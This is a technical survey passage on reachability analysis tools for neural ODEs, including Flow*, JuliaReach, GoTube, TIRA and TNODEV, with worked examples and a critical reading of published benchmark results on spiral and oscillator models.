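Flow* and JuliaReach are general tools for differential equations, and a neural ODE can go into either as an ordinary nonlinear equation. Their Taylor-model methods start from the integral form of that equation:

z(τ) = z₀ + ∫₀^τ g(z(s)) ds

The Picard operator substitutes a candidate function for z into the right-hand side of the integral equation, which gives a new function. The true solution is the function the operator leaves unchanged. Polynomials are easy to integrate, so the operator can also be applied to Taylor models, as *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) explains.

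*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) states one step of its method as a theorem, which it credits to earlier work. The tool first builds a polynomial p. It starts from z₀, applies the Picard operator and keeps terms up to first order, then applies the operator again and keeps terms up to second order, and so on up to the chosen order k. The resulting polynomial is accurate but comes with no guarantee.

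The tool must then find an interval that covers the error. It starts with a trial interval I₀, applies the Picard operator to p + I₀ and subtracts p, which leaves a new interval I₁. If I₁ fits inside I₀, every solution lies in p + I₁, and applying the operator again may narrow the interval further. If it doesn't fit, the tool tries a larger I₀. The test works because the operator then maps the functions enclosed by the Taylor model back into the same enclosure, so the function it leaves unchanged, which is the solution, must also lie there. According to *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), most implementations of Taylor-model enclosures rely on some version of this test.

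The equation ż = −z, with a starting interval of [1, 1.1] and a step of 0.1, shows the difference from plain interval arithmetic. Two Picard passes give

p = z₀ − z₀τ + z₀τ²/2

Applying the operator to p + I₀ leaves a remainder of −z₀τ³/6 − τI₀. A guess of ±0.0001 for I₀ gives I₁ = [−0.000193, 0.00001], which extends below the guess. A guess of ±0.0003 gives [−0.000213, 0.00003], which lies inside the guess. At the end of the step p equals 0.905z₀, so the enclosure is about [0.9048, 0.9955], compared with a true range of [0.9048, 0.9953]. Term-by-term interval evaluation gave [0.894, 1.006] for the same step. The new enclosure is tighter partly because of the higher order, but mostly because z₀ is kept as a symbol until the end.

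With a tanh network, each pass also requires the tool to replace every tanh with a polynomial in the neuron's input and bound the approximation error.

The next step starts from the Taylor model at the end of this one. Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, attribute the method's resistance to the wrapping effect to the polynomial, which preserves the dependence on the initial state. The remainder is still a box, however, and would suffer from wrapping if the tool simply passed it to the next step. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) describes how Flow* stores each step as a composition of two Taylor models, a technique called preconditioning. Roughly, one maps the original initial set to a rescaled set at the start of the step, and the other maps that rescaled set to the states during the step. Choosing good coordinates for the rescaled set slows the growth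 of the remainder. However, a user who wants to check a safety property or plot the flowpipe must first compose the two models symbolically, which can take a lot of computation. Flow* also accounts for floating-point rounding.

High-order polynomials require more computation as the number of state variables grows. A polynomial of total order 5 in two state variables and time has up to 56 terms. With 12 state variables, it has up to 8,568, and the tool needs one such polynomial for each state variable. Tools can reduce the computation by moving terms with tiny coefficients into the remainder.

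*JuliaReach* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolbox with two main packages, one for reachability algorithms and one, LazySets, for calculations with convex sets. "Lazy" means that the library can delay computing a set until it is needed. For nonlinear neural ODEs, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used JuliaReach's Taylor-model algorithm TMJets21a, which has separate orders for time and for the initial state. They set these to 5 and 1, which gives at most 78 terms per coordinate in 12 dimensions. Because the order in the initial state is 1, the set at any moment is an affine image of the initial box plus a remainder box. This is a zonotope, so it can't bend as a full Taylor model can.

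### Writing a network out for Flow*

NNVODE, JuliaReach and GoTube accept a network in matrix form, such as

ż = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Flow* needs a separate formula for each coordinate of ż. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues work through a network with two states and five tanh neurons. Each neuron appears once in matrix form, but the separate formulas for ż₁ and ż₂ are weighted sums of the same five tanh terms, with different weights, so writing them out takes ten tanh terms.

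The repetition gets much worse with depth, because the expression for each neuron in the second hidden layer contains a copy of the whole first layer. For five states and two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons, the written-out equations contain 100 outer tanh terms, each with 20 more inside it, for a total of 2,100 from a network of only 40 neurons. Unless the software detects the repeated terms, it has to expand all 2,100 in every Picard pass.

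Writing the equations out also makes mistakes more likely. In the paper's example, the formula for ż₂ ends with the bias that belongs to ż₁. A script can prevent such mistakes, but every user who wants to run Flow* on a new model needs one.

The encoding is probably only part of the difficulty. Shen and Chou find that pushing Taylor models directly through a network tends to give loose bounds if the models are linear, and takes too much computation if they are of higher order. That would apply to any tool of this type, however the user enters the network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not measure the effect of the encoding separately from that of the Taylor models.

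### Sampled trajectories in GoTube

GoTube builds a tube around a single simulated trajectory instead of propagating a set from step to step. This trajectory starts at x₀, the centre of a ball of starting points. The tube's radius at time t has to be m*, the largest distance at that time between this trajectory and any other from the ball. GoTube can't simulate every trajectory, so it estimates m* from a sample.

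*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) gives GoTube's formulas and uses its tubes to decide when an expert should take over from a robot controller in training. If m̄ is the largest distance at time t between the central trajectory and any trajectory from a sampled starting point, GoTube's candidate tube has radius μm̄, where μ is a number above 1 that the user chooses. The extra width allows for trajectories that GoTube did not sample.

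To see how much of the ball the sample accounts for, GoTube estimates a local Lipschitz constant λ at each sampled point, which measures how quickly d changes as the starting point moves away from x. It also estimates Δλ, a limit on how fast λ itself can increase. Within a distance r of x, the distance d can then grow by at most λr + Δλr². Setting this equal to the remaining margin, μm̄ − d, and solving for r gives

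r = (−λ + √(λ² + 4Δλ(μm̄ − d))) / (2Δλ)

If the two estimates are right, every trajectory that starts within r of the sample x stays inside the proposed tube. These starting points form a cap on the surface of the ball. GoTube only needs to cover the surface, because the trajectory that ends up farthest from the centre always starts there. It adds samples until the caps cover enough of the surface to reach the user's chosen confidence level.

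Suppose m̄ = 0.1, λ = 1 and Δλ = 2. With μ = 1.5, the proposed radius is 0.15, and the farthest sampled point gets a cap of radius 0.046. With μ = 1.1, the cap's radius shrinks to 0.0098. In two dimensions the surface is a circle, so GoTube would need about five times as many of the smaller caps. In 12 dimensions the area of a cap scales with the eleventh power of its radius, so the smaller cap covers about 20 million times less area. A tight tube for a large model can therefore require a huge number of samples.

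Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran GoTube with μ = 1.5. When the sample is large, m̄ is close to m*, so this setting makes the tube about 50% too wide.

The guarantee is statistical because GoTube estimates Δλ from the sampled points and does not derive a bound that holds everywhere. For any γ between 0 and 1, a large enough sample ensures that

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ

(*TubeDAgger* reverses the inequality inside the brackets, which would mean that the tube is too small.) With γ = 0.01, the value in the NNVODE comparison, the tube is wide enough with a probability of at least 99%. This probability is over GoTube's random sampling, so it doesn't mean that 1% of trajectories escape. In a successful run no trajectory leaves the tube, and in an unlucky run those from some part of the ball do. The formula also covers only a single time t, so on its own it doesn't give 99% confidence for all the steps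 of a long tube together.

GoTube measures each distance from the original ball rather than from a previous enclosure, so it avoids the wrapping effect and errors do not build up.

### Mixed monotonicity in TIRA

Bounding all trajectories from a box is easy when the system is monotone, meaning that raising one coordinate of the state never lowers the rate of change of any other coordinate. A trajectory that starts lower in every coordinate then stays lower, so simulating the lowest and highest corners of the box is enough. Equivalently, every off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian J is non-negative, where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of gᵢ with respect to zⱼ.

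Trained neural ODEs are rarely monotone. Mixed monotonicity handles this by building a monotone system of twice the dimension, which requires only bounds on the Jacobian. *TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) included the method in a MATLAB toolbox for computing interval boxes. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) applied it to neural ODEs.

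The bounds on the Jacobian must hold everywhere trajectories go between time 0 and T, so the method first needs a flowpipe. Sayed and colleagues compute one with CORA. The flowpipe can be fairly loose because it is used only to bound derivatives.

For ż = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, the Jacobian is J = W₂SW₁, where S is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of tanh at each neuron's input. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) gives a simple rule for bounding these slopes. The slope of tanh peaks at 1 for an input of 0 and falls on both sides. Over an interval, the minimum slope is therefore at one of the ends, and the maximum is at 0 if the interval contains 0 and at an end otherwise. For inputs between −0.5 and 1, for example, the slope lies between 0.42 and 1. Multiplying the matrices in interval arithmetic turns these ranges into a lower bound a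 and an upper bound b for each entry Jᵢⱼ. Similar rules cover almost every activation function in use.

**Building the decomposition function.** Write z for the lower bound of the box and ẑ for its upper bound. The decomposition function D(z, ẑ) has one component for each coordinate:

Dᵢ(z, ẑ) = gᵢ(ξ) + Σ αᵢⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

Here ξ is a mixture of z and ẑ, with ξᵢ = zᵢ. For every other coordinate j, the choice depends on the midpoint of the bounds on Jᵢⱼ:

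- If the midpoint is zero or positive, ξⱼ = zⱼ and αᵢⱼ = max(0, −a).
- If the midpoint is negative, ξⱼ = ẑⱼ and αᵢⱼ = max(0, b).

If an entry keeps the same sign throughout the flowpipe, α is zero and the rule picks the less favourable end of the box. Otherwise, α shifts the entry until it has one sign. For example, an entry between −0.2 and 0.6 has a midpoint of 0.2, so the rule uses zⱼ and adds 0.2(zⱼ − ẑⱼ), which moves the derivative with respect to zⱼ into the range from 0 to 0.8. Using ẑⱼ would also work but would need a shift of 0.6. Smaller shifts are better because shifting makes the box grow faster.

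The resulting function never decreases when another coordinate of z rises, and it never increases when any coordinate of ẑ rises. When z and ẑ are equal, it reduces to g.

**Integrating the doubled system.** The tool then solves

ż = D(z, ẑ), with z(0) at the lowest corner of the input box

ẑ′ = D(ẑ, z), with ẑ(0) at the highest corner

where ẑ′ is the rate of change of ẑ. At time T, z and ẑ are the lower and upper bounds on the reachable set. To escape through the lower bound, a real trajectory would first have to touch it in some coordinate i. At that moment the two agree in coordinate i, and D assumes the least favourable values for all the others, so the bound is moving up no faster than the trajectory and the trajectory cannot cross it. This also explains why the diagonal of the Jacobian needs no shift.

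The argument assumes that the Jacobian bounds hold throughout the box between z and ẑ. If that box extends beyond the flowpipe used to compute the bounds, the proof needs an extra check to cover it. TIRA solves the doubled system with an ordinary Runge–Kutta method and does not account for the method's numerical error.

Apart from the initial flowpipe, the work consists of one round of Jacobian bounds and one simulation with 2n equations. For a monotone system, Meyer and colleagues proved that the result is the smallest possible box. For other systems it can be much larger. In Moore's rotation, the off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1, so no shifts are necessary. The widths of the box then obey

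ẇ₁ = w₂, ẇ₂ = w₁

and a square box grows as eᵗ. Over one full turn it grows by the same factor of about 535 that upright boxes approach as their steps shrink, so the doubled system in effect redraws the box continuously.

TIRA also has a sampled-data version of mixed monotonicity, which avoids this. It uses bounds on the sensitivity matrix, the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state. For each coordinate, the tool simulates the original system from two opposite corners of the input box and widens the result if the sign of any relevant sensitivity is uncertain. After a full turn of Moore's rotation, the sensitivity matrix is the identity, and the method would return the original square exactly.

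The hard step is bounding the sensitivities of a nonlinear system. TIRA can derive guaranteed bounds from the Jacobian with interval arithmetic, but Meyer and colleagues describe these as overly conservative. It can also estimate the bounds by sampling, then use optimisation to search for values outside them. These estimates are much better, but neither they nor a reachable set computed from them is formally guaranteed.

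### Incremental and boundary-only variants

The basic method covers the whole period from 0 to T in a single step. Sayed and colleagues also tested an incremental variant, which divides the period into shorter steps and uses the box from each step as the input to the next. They note that this can give tighter results but takes more computation.

Shorter time steps can improve the doubled system's results only by tightening the Jacobian bounds. The system's equations depend only on the current z and ẑ, so stopping and restarting from the same box changes nothing by itself. Bounds computed over a shorter flowpipe may be narrower and require smaller shifts, but if every off-diagonal entry already keeps one sign, no shifts are needed. In the sampled-data version, shorter steps make the sensitivities easier to bound, but the tool has to compute a new box after each step. In Moore's rotation, eight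 steps per turn would bring back the 16-fold growth in side length.

The boundary-only variant works because the flow of a neural ODE is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. The flow can be inverted because running the equation backwards in time recovers the starting point. If the input set is closed and bounded, the flow maps its boundary to the boundary of the reachable set, and its interior to the interior. The extreme values of each coordinate lie on the boundary of the reachable set, so a tool can find a box that contains the whole reachable set by following only the boundary of the input set.

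The boundary of an n-dimensional box consists of 2n faces, each with one coordinate fixed. The tool analyses each face separately and draws a box around all the results. This takes 24 runs in 12 dimensions, and the number of runs grows linearly with dimension. Each face has zero width in one direction, which usually makes its enclosure smaller. For Moore's rotation, analysing the faces separately would roughly halve the side of the final box.

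In 2024, Liang and colleagues published a related method, which Sayed and colleagues list among the tools for neural ODEs. It uses CORA to propagate the boundary as zonotopes and also applies to other invertible networks.

With either method, the enclosures of the faces may form a hollow shell around the interior of the reachable set. Checking only the shell could then miss an unsafe region in the middle. Drawing a box around the whole shell avoids this by including the interior. The argument also requires the map to be invertible, so in a GNODE it covers the ODE block but not a ReLU layer, which maps many different inputs to the same output.

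### Input splitting in TNODEV

TNODEV puts mixed monotonicity inside a loop. If its initial search for a counterexample finds nothing, it places the whole input set in a queue and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of cells from the queue.
2. Bound the reachable set of each cell.
3. Mark a cell as safe if its bounds satisfy the property.
4. Cut every other cell in half along one coordinate and return both halves to the queue.

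Every input belongs to some cell, so an empty queue proves the property for the whole input set. The cells are independent, so TNODEV can process a batch of them on several processors at once. An inconclusive run ends when it reaches a limit on time or on the number of iterations.

The property can be a box that must contain the final state, or a label that a classifier must assign to every input. Both are conditions on the state at time T. A requirement that must hold throughout a period, such as a minimum distance between two cars, needs additional treatment.

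Splitting can compensate for very loose bounds, but it may take many cells. In the earlier check that y exceeds 0.5 after one full turn of Moore's rotation, the doubled system's first box is about 54 units wide, too wide to prove the property. Each time the tool halves the cells in both directions, the boxes also halve in width, and the proof succeeds at 64 cells per side, or 4,096 in total. A single star set proves the same property without splitting. In n dimensions, halving every side once produces 2ⁿ cells, so the choice of which side to cut matters a great deal.

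Sayed and colleagues compare three rules for choosing which coordinate to cut a cell along. Each rule computes a score sᵢ for every coordinate i and selects the coordinate with the highest score. In the formulas, rᵢ is half the cell's width in coordinate i.

**The naive rule** cuts the widest side:

sᵢ = rᵢ

Cutting the widest side first takes no extra computation, but it ignores the model, so a wide side with little influence on the output gets cut before a narrow side with a lot.

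**The most-sensitive-input-radius rule** (MSIR) multiplies the half-width by the largest absolute value that any entry in column i of the Jacobian can take over the cell:

sᵢ = rᵢ · maxₖ max(|aₖᵢ|, |bₖᵢ|)

where aₖᵢ and bₖᵢ are the lower and upper bounds on Jₖᵢ. For a cell with half-widths 0.5 and 0.1, and largest column entries 0.2 and 3, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3. MSIR cuts the second side, while the naive rule would cut the first. The only added cost is that of bounding the Jacobian, which is negligible next to a reachability run. Because the Jacobian describes rates of change and not the final state, MSIR can still misjudge a coordinate whose influence on the output builds up indirectly over time.

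**The interval-norm-gradient rule** (ING) measures how the size of the computed set responds when the cell moves. Let w be the sum of the widths of the computed box. The rule shifts the centre of the cell by a small distance δ along coordinate i, keeps its half-widths fixed, and runs the reachability analysis again to get a new sum wᵢ:

sᵢ = |wᵢ − w| / δ

This takes n extra reachability runs for every cut, or 12 for a 12-dimensional model. The score measures how the looseness changes when a cell moves, but the choice requires knowing how it changes when a cut makes the cell narrower. In a linear system, the width of the computed box does not depend on where the cell is, so every score is zero apart from numerical noise and gives no basis for choosing a cut.

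Sayed and colleagues recommend MSIR as the default.

TNODEV can also verify control loops and GNODEs, though it has no methods of its own for discrete layers. For the image classifiers, it uses NNV 2.0 for the layers before and after the ODE block and encloses the set entering the block in a box. The ODE blocks in these classifiers are linear, so TNODEV replaces the doubled system with the matrix exponential M = e^(AT). A box with centre c and half-widths r becomes a box with centre Mc + k′ and half-widths |M|r, where k′ is the contribution of the biases and |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. This is the smallest box that contains the exact output set for the input box. It loses the shape of that set, which a star set would keep, but it avoids the wrapping that the doubled system causes when a large matrix connects many coordinates.

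### Other tools and a comparison

Sayed and colleagues also list ModelVerification.jl, a Julia toolbox from 2025 that supports neural ODEs as well as feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks. It offers deterministic guarantees but no input splitting for neural ODEs. An earlier paper by the same group uses an indirect method. A residual network with one block computes z + g(z), the same as a single Euler step of length 1 for a neural ODE. The method bounds the difference between the two models, so a property proved for one with a suitable safety margin also holds for the other.

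DiffReach, which Shen and Chou released in 2026, runs Taylor-model steps on a GPU. It accepts learned neural ODEs as the dynamics of a robot, with or without a neural controller. Full Taylor models suit GPUs poorly because they have many terms and the number varies, so DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, products of a variable with time. For the network, it uses CROWN, which bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto built a simpler tool, a verified interval solver that runs entirely within one GPU program and can process many subdivided sets in parallel. They present it for cyber-physical systems in general, not specifically for neural ODEs.

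In the table below, "single block" means a model consisting only of one neural ODE block. The last column covers input-set splitting only for neural ODEs, though some of the tools can split input sets in other settings.

| Tool | Sets | Guarantee | Neural ODE models | Input splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNVODE, NNV 2.0 | Star sets and zonotopes | Deterministic | GNODEs and control loops | No |
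| CORA | Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes | Deterministic | Single block | No |
| CORA with boundary analysis (Liang and colleagues) | Zonotopes | Deterministic | Single block | No |
| Flow* | Taylor models | Deterministic | Single block, written out by coordinate | None in the NNVODE comparison |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models for nonlinear blocks | Deterministic | Single block | None in the NNVODE comparison |
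| GoTube | Balls or ellipsoids | Statistical, with confidence 1 − γ | Single block | No |
| TIRA (mixed monotonicity) | Interval boxes | Deterministic, neglecting solver error | Single block | No |
| TNODEV | Interval boxes | Deterministic, with the same reservation for the doubled system | Single block, control loops, and GNODEs with help from NNV | Yes, with three rules |
| ModelVerification.jl | Several | Deterministic | Neural ODEs | No |
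| DiffReach | Linear or nearly linear Taylor models | Deterministic | Learned dynamics, with or without a neural controller | Yes, in parallel |

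## Two-dimensional spirals

The spiral is the smallest of the benchmarks. It has two state variables, and its trajectories wind around a central point. It descends from an example in the 2018 paper that introduced neural ODEs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two versions, each with a hidden layer of ten neurons. The nonlinear version applies tanh to the hidden layer:

ẋ = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

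Here W₁ is a 10 × 2 matrix and W₂ is a 2 × 10 matrix. The linear version leaves out the tanh, so the two layers collapse into one:

ẋ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Ax + b, where A = W₂W₁ and b = W₂b₁ + b₂

A is 2 × 2 and b has two entries, so the network's 52 weights and biases reduce to six numbers. Trajectories spiral inwards if A has eigenvalues −a ± iω with a > 0. In suitable coordinates, every point turns around the centre at the same rate ω and approaches it at the same rate a, so a set of starting points keeps its shape as it turns and shrinks. In the tanh version, these rates vary from place to place, so the set also bends.

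### Runtimes over 10 seconds

The 2022 comparison covered 10 seconds of motion from input sets of three sizes, with a time limit of two hours per run. The runtimes below are in seconds.

| Version | Input radius | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 4.0 | No result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Linear | 0.05 | 3.7 | No result | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Linear | 0.1 | 3.7 | No result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
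| Tanh | 0.01 | Timed out | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Tanh | 0.05 | Timed out | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Tanh | 0.1 | Timed out | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |

Flow* was the fastest tool on the linear spiral and the only one that failed on the tanh spiral. It needs a separate formula for each coordinate, but that can't fully explain the failure, because with a single hidden layer the written-out equations contain just 20 tanh terms, none of them nested. The settings were also demanding. On the tanh version, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used a polynomial order between 6 and 20 and steps of 0.002, so a full run takes 5,000 steps. At order 20, a polynomial in two state variables and time can have 1,771 terms. To finish within two hours, Flow* would have had to average less than 1.44 seconds per step. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried about three to five settings per benchmark and note that they are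 not experts in every tool, so a specialist might get Flow* to finish.

GoTube had the opposite problem and returned nothing for the linear version, although that is the easier system.

The size of the input set made almost no difference to the runtimes. JuliaReach and NNVODE were slowest on the smallest set, which should be the easiest, most likely because it came first in each series. Julia compiles a function the first time a program calls it, which could explain JuliaReach's extra 3 seconds on the linear version and 17 on the tanh version. If so, JuliaReach was slightly faster than NNVODE on the tanh spiral, taking about 42 seconds compared with 46.

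JuliaReach also produced the smallest sets on the tanh spiral, though Manzanas Lopez and colleagues judged this from plots and gave no areas or widths. In their comparison, JuliaReach's sets were the smallest on every benchmark except the linear spiral. NNVODE's star sets for that benchmark are exact at each time step but leave out the times in between, so a sound flowpipe, which must cover those times too, has to be somewhat larger.

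### Interval boxes on the tanh spiral

In 2025, Sayed and colleagues tested the interval methods in TIRA on the tanh spiral over 1 second instead of 10. They compared the doubled system and the sampled-data method with CORA and NNV 2.0. A lower tightness score means a tighter set.

| Method | Tightness score | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 1.61 | 19.64 |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.15 | 70.83 |
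| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 |
| Doubled system, single step | 24.59 | 0.66 |
| Doubled system, incremental | 24.59 | 63.13 |
| Doubled system, boundary only | 12.05 | 2.84 |
| Sampled-data, single step | 12.14 | 0.95 |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 23.24 | 111.16 |
| Sampled-data, boundary only | 12.14 | 4.35 |

The score seems to be the area of the computed set divided by an estimate of the true area. It can't be the area alone, because all the sets fit into a plot that covers only a few square units. If so, CORA's set was 61% larger than the estimated true area, and the single-step box was almost 25 times that area.

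Sayed and colleagues report that the box was 25 times faster to compute than CORA's result and 6 times faster than NNV 2.0's, but their timings work out to about 30 and 26 times.

Dividing the one-second interval into shorter steps left the doubled system's score at 24.59 and increased its runtime almost a hundredfold. The Jacobian bounds were probably already good enough without the shorter steps. The extra boxes between steps nearly doubled the sampled-data method's score.

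Following only the boundary of the input set helped more. It halved the area for the doubled system and still took less than 3 seconds. With CORA it gave the tightest set of all, only 15% too large, but took 3.6 times as long as the ordinary analysis. An increase of roughly that size is unsurprising because a square has four edges to analyse.

Sayed and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with TNODEV, which uses the doubled system. This time they reported the geometric mean width, which is the side length of a square with the same area as the computed set.

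| Tool | Mean width | Corresponding area | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 2.031 | 4.12 | 0.30 |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 0.26 | 4.20 |
| CORA | 0.467 | 0.22 | 24.99 |

TNODEV's set has 16 times the area of NNV 2.0's and 19 times the area of CORA's. The corresponding ratios from the 2025 scores are 14 and 15. TNODEV's set is only four times as wide as NNV 2.0's, but this ratio is smaller than the 2025 ones mostly because it compares width instead of area.

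The small gap between NNV 2.0 and CORA may only reflect how Sayed and colleagues measured the sets. For CORA, they computed the area of the zonotope itself, but for NNV 2.0 they computed the area of the tightest axis-aligned box around the star set. NNV 2.0 calls CORA for nonlinear blocks, so the underlying sets could be nearly identical.

TNODEV's time is 0.30 seconds, although it starts from a CORA flowpipe and CORA took 24.99 seconds to analyse the same model in the comparison. Either TNODEV uses a much coarser flowpipe or the 0.30 seconds excludes the time to compute it.

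### Why rotation is hard on boxes

Sayed and colleagues say the result is loose because the spiral rotates the input square and an upright box has to enclose the rotated set. That can't account for a factor of four in width, because NNV 2.0's figure of 0.507 is also for an upright box that contains every reachable state. TNODEV therefore loses tightness while computing the box, not by using a box to represent the final set.

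A simple linear spiral shows how:

ẋ₁ = −ax₁ − ωx₂

ẋ₂ = ωx₁ − ax₂

After time t, a square of starting points has turned by an angle θ = ωt, and its sides have shrunk by a factor of e^(−at). The doubled system pairs the lowest x₁ with the highest x₂, even if no trajectory has both, so the widths w₁ and w₂ of the box feed each other, as in Moore's rotation:

ẇ₁ = −aw₁ + ωw₂

ẇ₂ = ωw₁ − aw₂

For a square box, both widths change by a factor of e^((ω−a)t). Dividing by the true shrinkage, e^(−at), leaves e^(ωt), or e^θ. The decay rate a cancels, so the relative looseness from this continuous form of the wrapping effect depends only on how far the set has turned.

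| Angle turned | Area of the smallest upright box, relative to the true set | Area of the doubled system's box, relative to the true set |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 2 | 4.8 |
| 90° | 1 | 23 |
| 180° | 1 | 535 |

After a quarter turn, the true square is upright again and fits its box exactly, but the doubled system's box is 23 times too large. The tanh spiral makes about a quarter turn in the 1-second test, from around (2, 0) to a point above and slightly left of the origin. The published score of 24.59 is closer to 23 than one would expect from such a rough model, since the tanh spiral doesn't turn uniformly.

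CORA's zonotopes turn with the flow, so they lose tightness mainly in linearising the tanh.

The same formula may explain why boxes are much tighter over a horizon of 1 second than over the 10 seconds used in 2022. If a linear spiral made a quarter turn every second, the doubled system's box would be about 6.6 million times too wide after 10 seconds, or two and a half turns.

### Proving a safety property by splitting

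Sayed and colleagues also used TNODEV to check whether every trajectory that starts with x₁ between 1.8 and 2.2 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2 ends in a safe set, with x₁ between −2 and 0.1 and x₂ between 1.2 and 5. They chose the safe set themselves and used it for both versions of the spiral. The input radius of 0.2 is twice the largest one from 2022.

| Version | Splitting rule | Cells proved safe | Iterations | Time | Verdict |
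|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Naive | 3 | 5 | 15.60 s | SAFE |
| Tanh | MSIR | 2 | 3 | 10.78 s | SAFE |
| Tanh | ING | 6 | 11 | 46.96 s | SAFE |
| Linear | Naive | 16 | 31 | 6.79 s | SAFE |
| Linear | MSIR | 15 | 29 | 6.50 s | SAFE |
| Linear | ING | 242 | 5,000 | 13.16 min | UNKNOWN |

On the tanh spiral, the box for the whole input set extended outside the safe set, so the first check was inconclusive. The box didn't need to shrink much to fit inside it. The safe set is 2.1 units wide and 3.8 tall, and the box had a mean width of 2.031.

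One cut makes a useful difference in both output coordinates, because each output width depends on both input widths. In the simple spiral with no decay, a cell with widths w₁ and w₂ has these widths after a quarter turn:

2.51w₁ + 2.30w₂ and 2.30w₁ + 2.51w₂

The full 0.4 × 0.4 input set gives a box of 1.92 × 1.92. Halving the input set along its first side gives two boxes of 1.42 × 1.46, so each side of the box shrinks by about a quarter. The two boxes have different centres, and TNODEV checks each separately against the safe set.

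The MSIR rule, which takes the Jacobian into account, needed only one cut. The starting square's sides are equal, so the naive rule had no basis for choosing its first cut and needed a second.

Splitting cost TNODEV its speed advantage over NNV 2.0. Its fastest proof took 10.78 seconds, about two and a half times as long as NNV 2.0's single reachability run, but still less than CORA's 24.99 seconds. Sayed and colleagues did not check the property with NNV 2.0. NNV 2.0 could probably have proved it in one run, because its reachable set was only a quarter as wide as TNODEV's and the safe set is large.

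The linear spiral needed more cells than the tanh version but less time, because each iteration took roughly 0.2 seconds rather than 3 or more. It shouldn't have needed any splitting, because the safe set is an axis-aligned box, so the smallest axis-aligned box around the reachable set fits inside it whenever the property is true. TNODEV's matrix-exponential method would have found that smallest box, but Sayed and colleagues used the method only for the image classifiers and kept the doubled system for the spiral.

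The ING rule failed on the linear version, reaching the limit of 5,000 iterations with 242 cells proved safe. Sayed and colleagues suggest that its local estimates can get it stuck in poor splitting choices. The linear spiral is an extreme case because the rule's scores are only numerical noise when the system is linear. If the noise makes the rule keep splitting the same side, the other stays at its full length of 0.4. In the quarter-turn example, the unsplit side alone produces an output box of 0.92 × 1.00, however thin the cell becomes. A cell close to the edge of the safe set might then never pass the check.

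## Damped oscillators and random networks: cost as the state grows

The spirals have only two state variables, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two other groups of models to test how runtime depends on the size of the state. One is a damped oscillator with up to two extra coordinates, on which they compared NNVODE's four methods for nonlinear blocks. The other is a series of six networks with random weights and up to five state variables. They ran only NNVODE on these models, and Sayed and colleagues left both groups out of their 2026 tests of TNODEV.

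### The oscillator models

A damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, swings back and forth and gradually loses energy to friction. Each model is a GNODE with an ODE block between two fully connected layers. The first layer maps two inputs to two, three or four state variables, and the last layer maps the block's final state to two outputs. The block always has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Only the number of state variables changes, so this is a fairly clean test of how the amount of computation grows with the state.

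The extra coordinates are an example of augmentation, which Dupont, Doucet and Teh introduced in *Augmented Neural ODEs* to overcome a limitation of neural ODEs, whose trajectories can't cross. For example, no neural ODE on a line can send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, because the two trajectories would have to meet. With a second coordinate that starts at zero, a half turn around the origin swaps the two points. Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues (2020) showed that a few extra coordinates also let a model learn higher-order dynamics, though the result is harder to interpret.

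A damped oscillator needs only two state variables, position and velocity, so the extra coordinates here mainly make the analysis harder without adding uncertainty to the inputs. The first layer maps a two-dimensional input set to a flat patch in three or four dimensions, and the patch stays flat unless the conversion to a zonotope encloses it in a box.

The activation function of the oscillator's block is unclear. The architecture table in the 2022 paper labels all the block's layers "fc", as it does for the linear spiral and the linear blocks in the image classifiers. If the oscillator's block were also linear, the star-set method would apply, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present the experiment as a comparison of methods for nonlinear blocks.

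The runtimes suggest that the block is nonlinear. If it were linear, its second derivatives would all be zero, so CORA would have no linearisation error to bound, and two more coordinates should add little to the runtime. According to NNV's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, the project keeps the code for its publications in a folder of examples. The scripts for this experiment would show whether the block is nonlinear.

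### Fixed and adaptive settings

The table gives runtimes in seconds, with the same limit of 7,200 seconds as for the spirals.

| Extra coordinates | State variables | Fixed zonotopes | Adaptive zonotopes | Fixed polynomial zonotopes | Adaptive polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 441.0 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

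Fixed-step zonotopes were the fastest on every model and the only method to finish the third. The adaptive zonotopes had already taken 4,205 seconds on the second model, so their timeout on the third shows only that their runtime grew by more than 71%. The runtime of the fixed polynomial zonotopes must have grown by a factor of more than 4.6 between the same two models, while that of the fixed-step zonotopes tripled.

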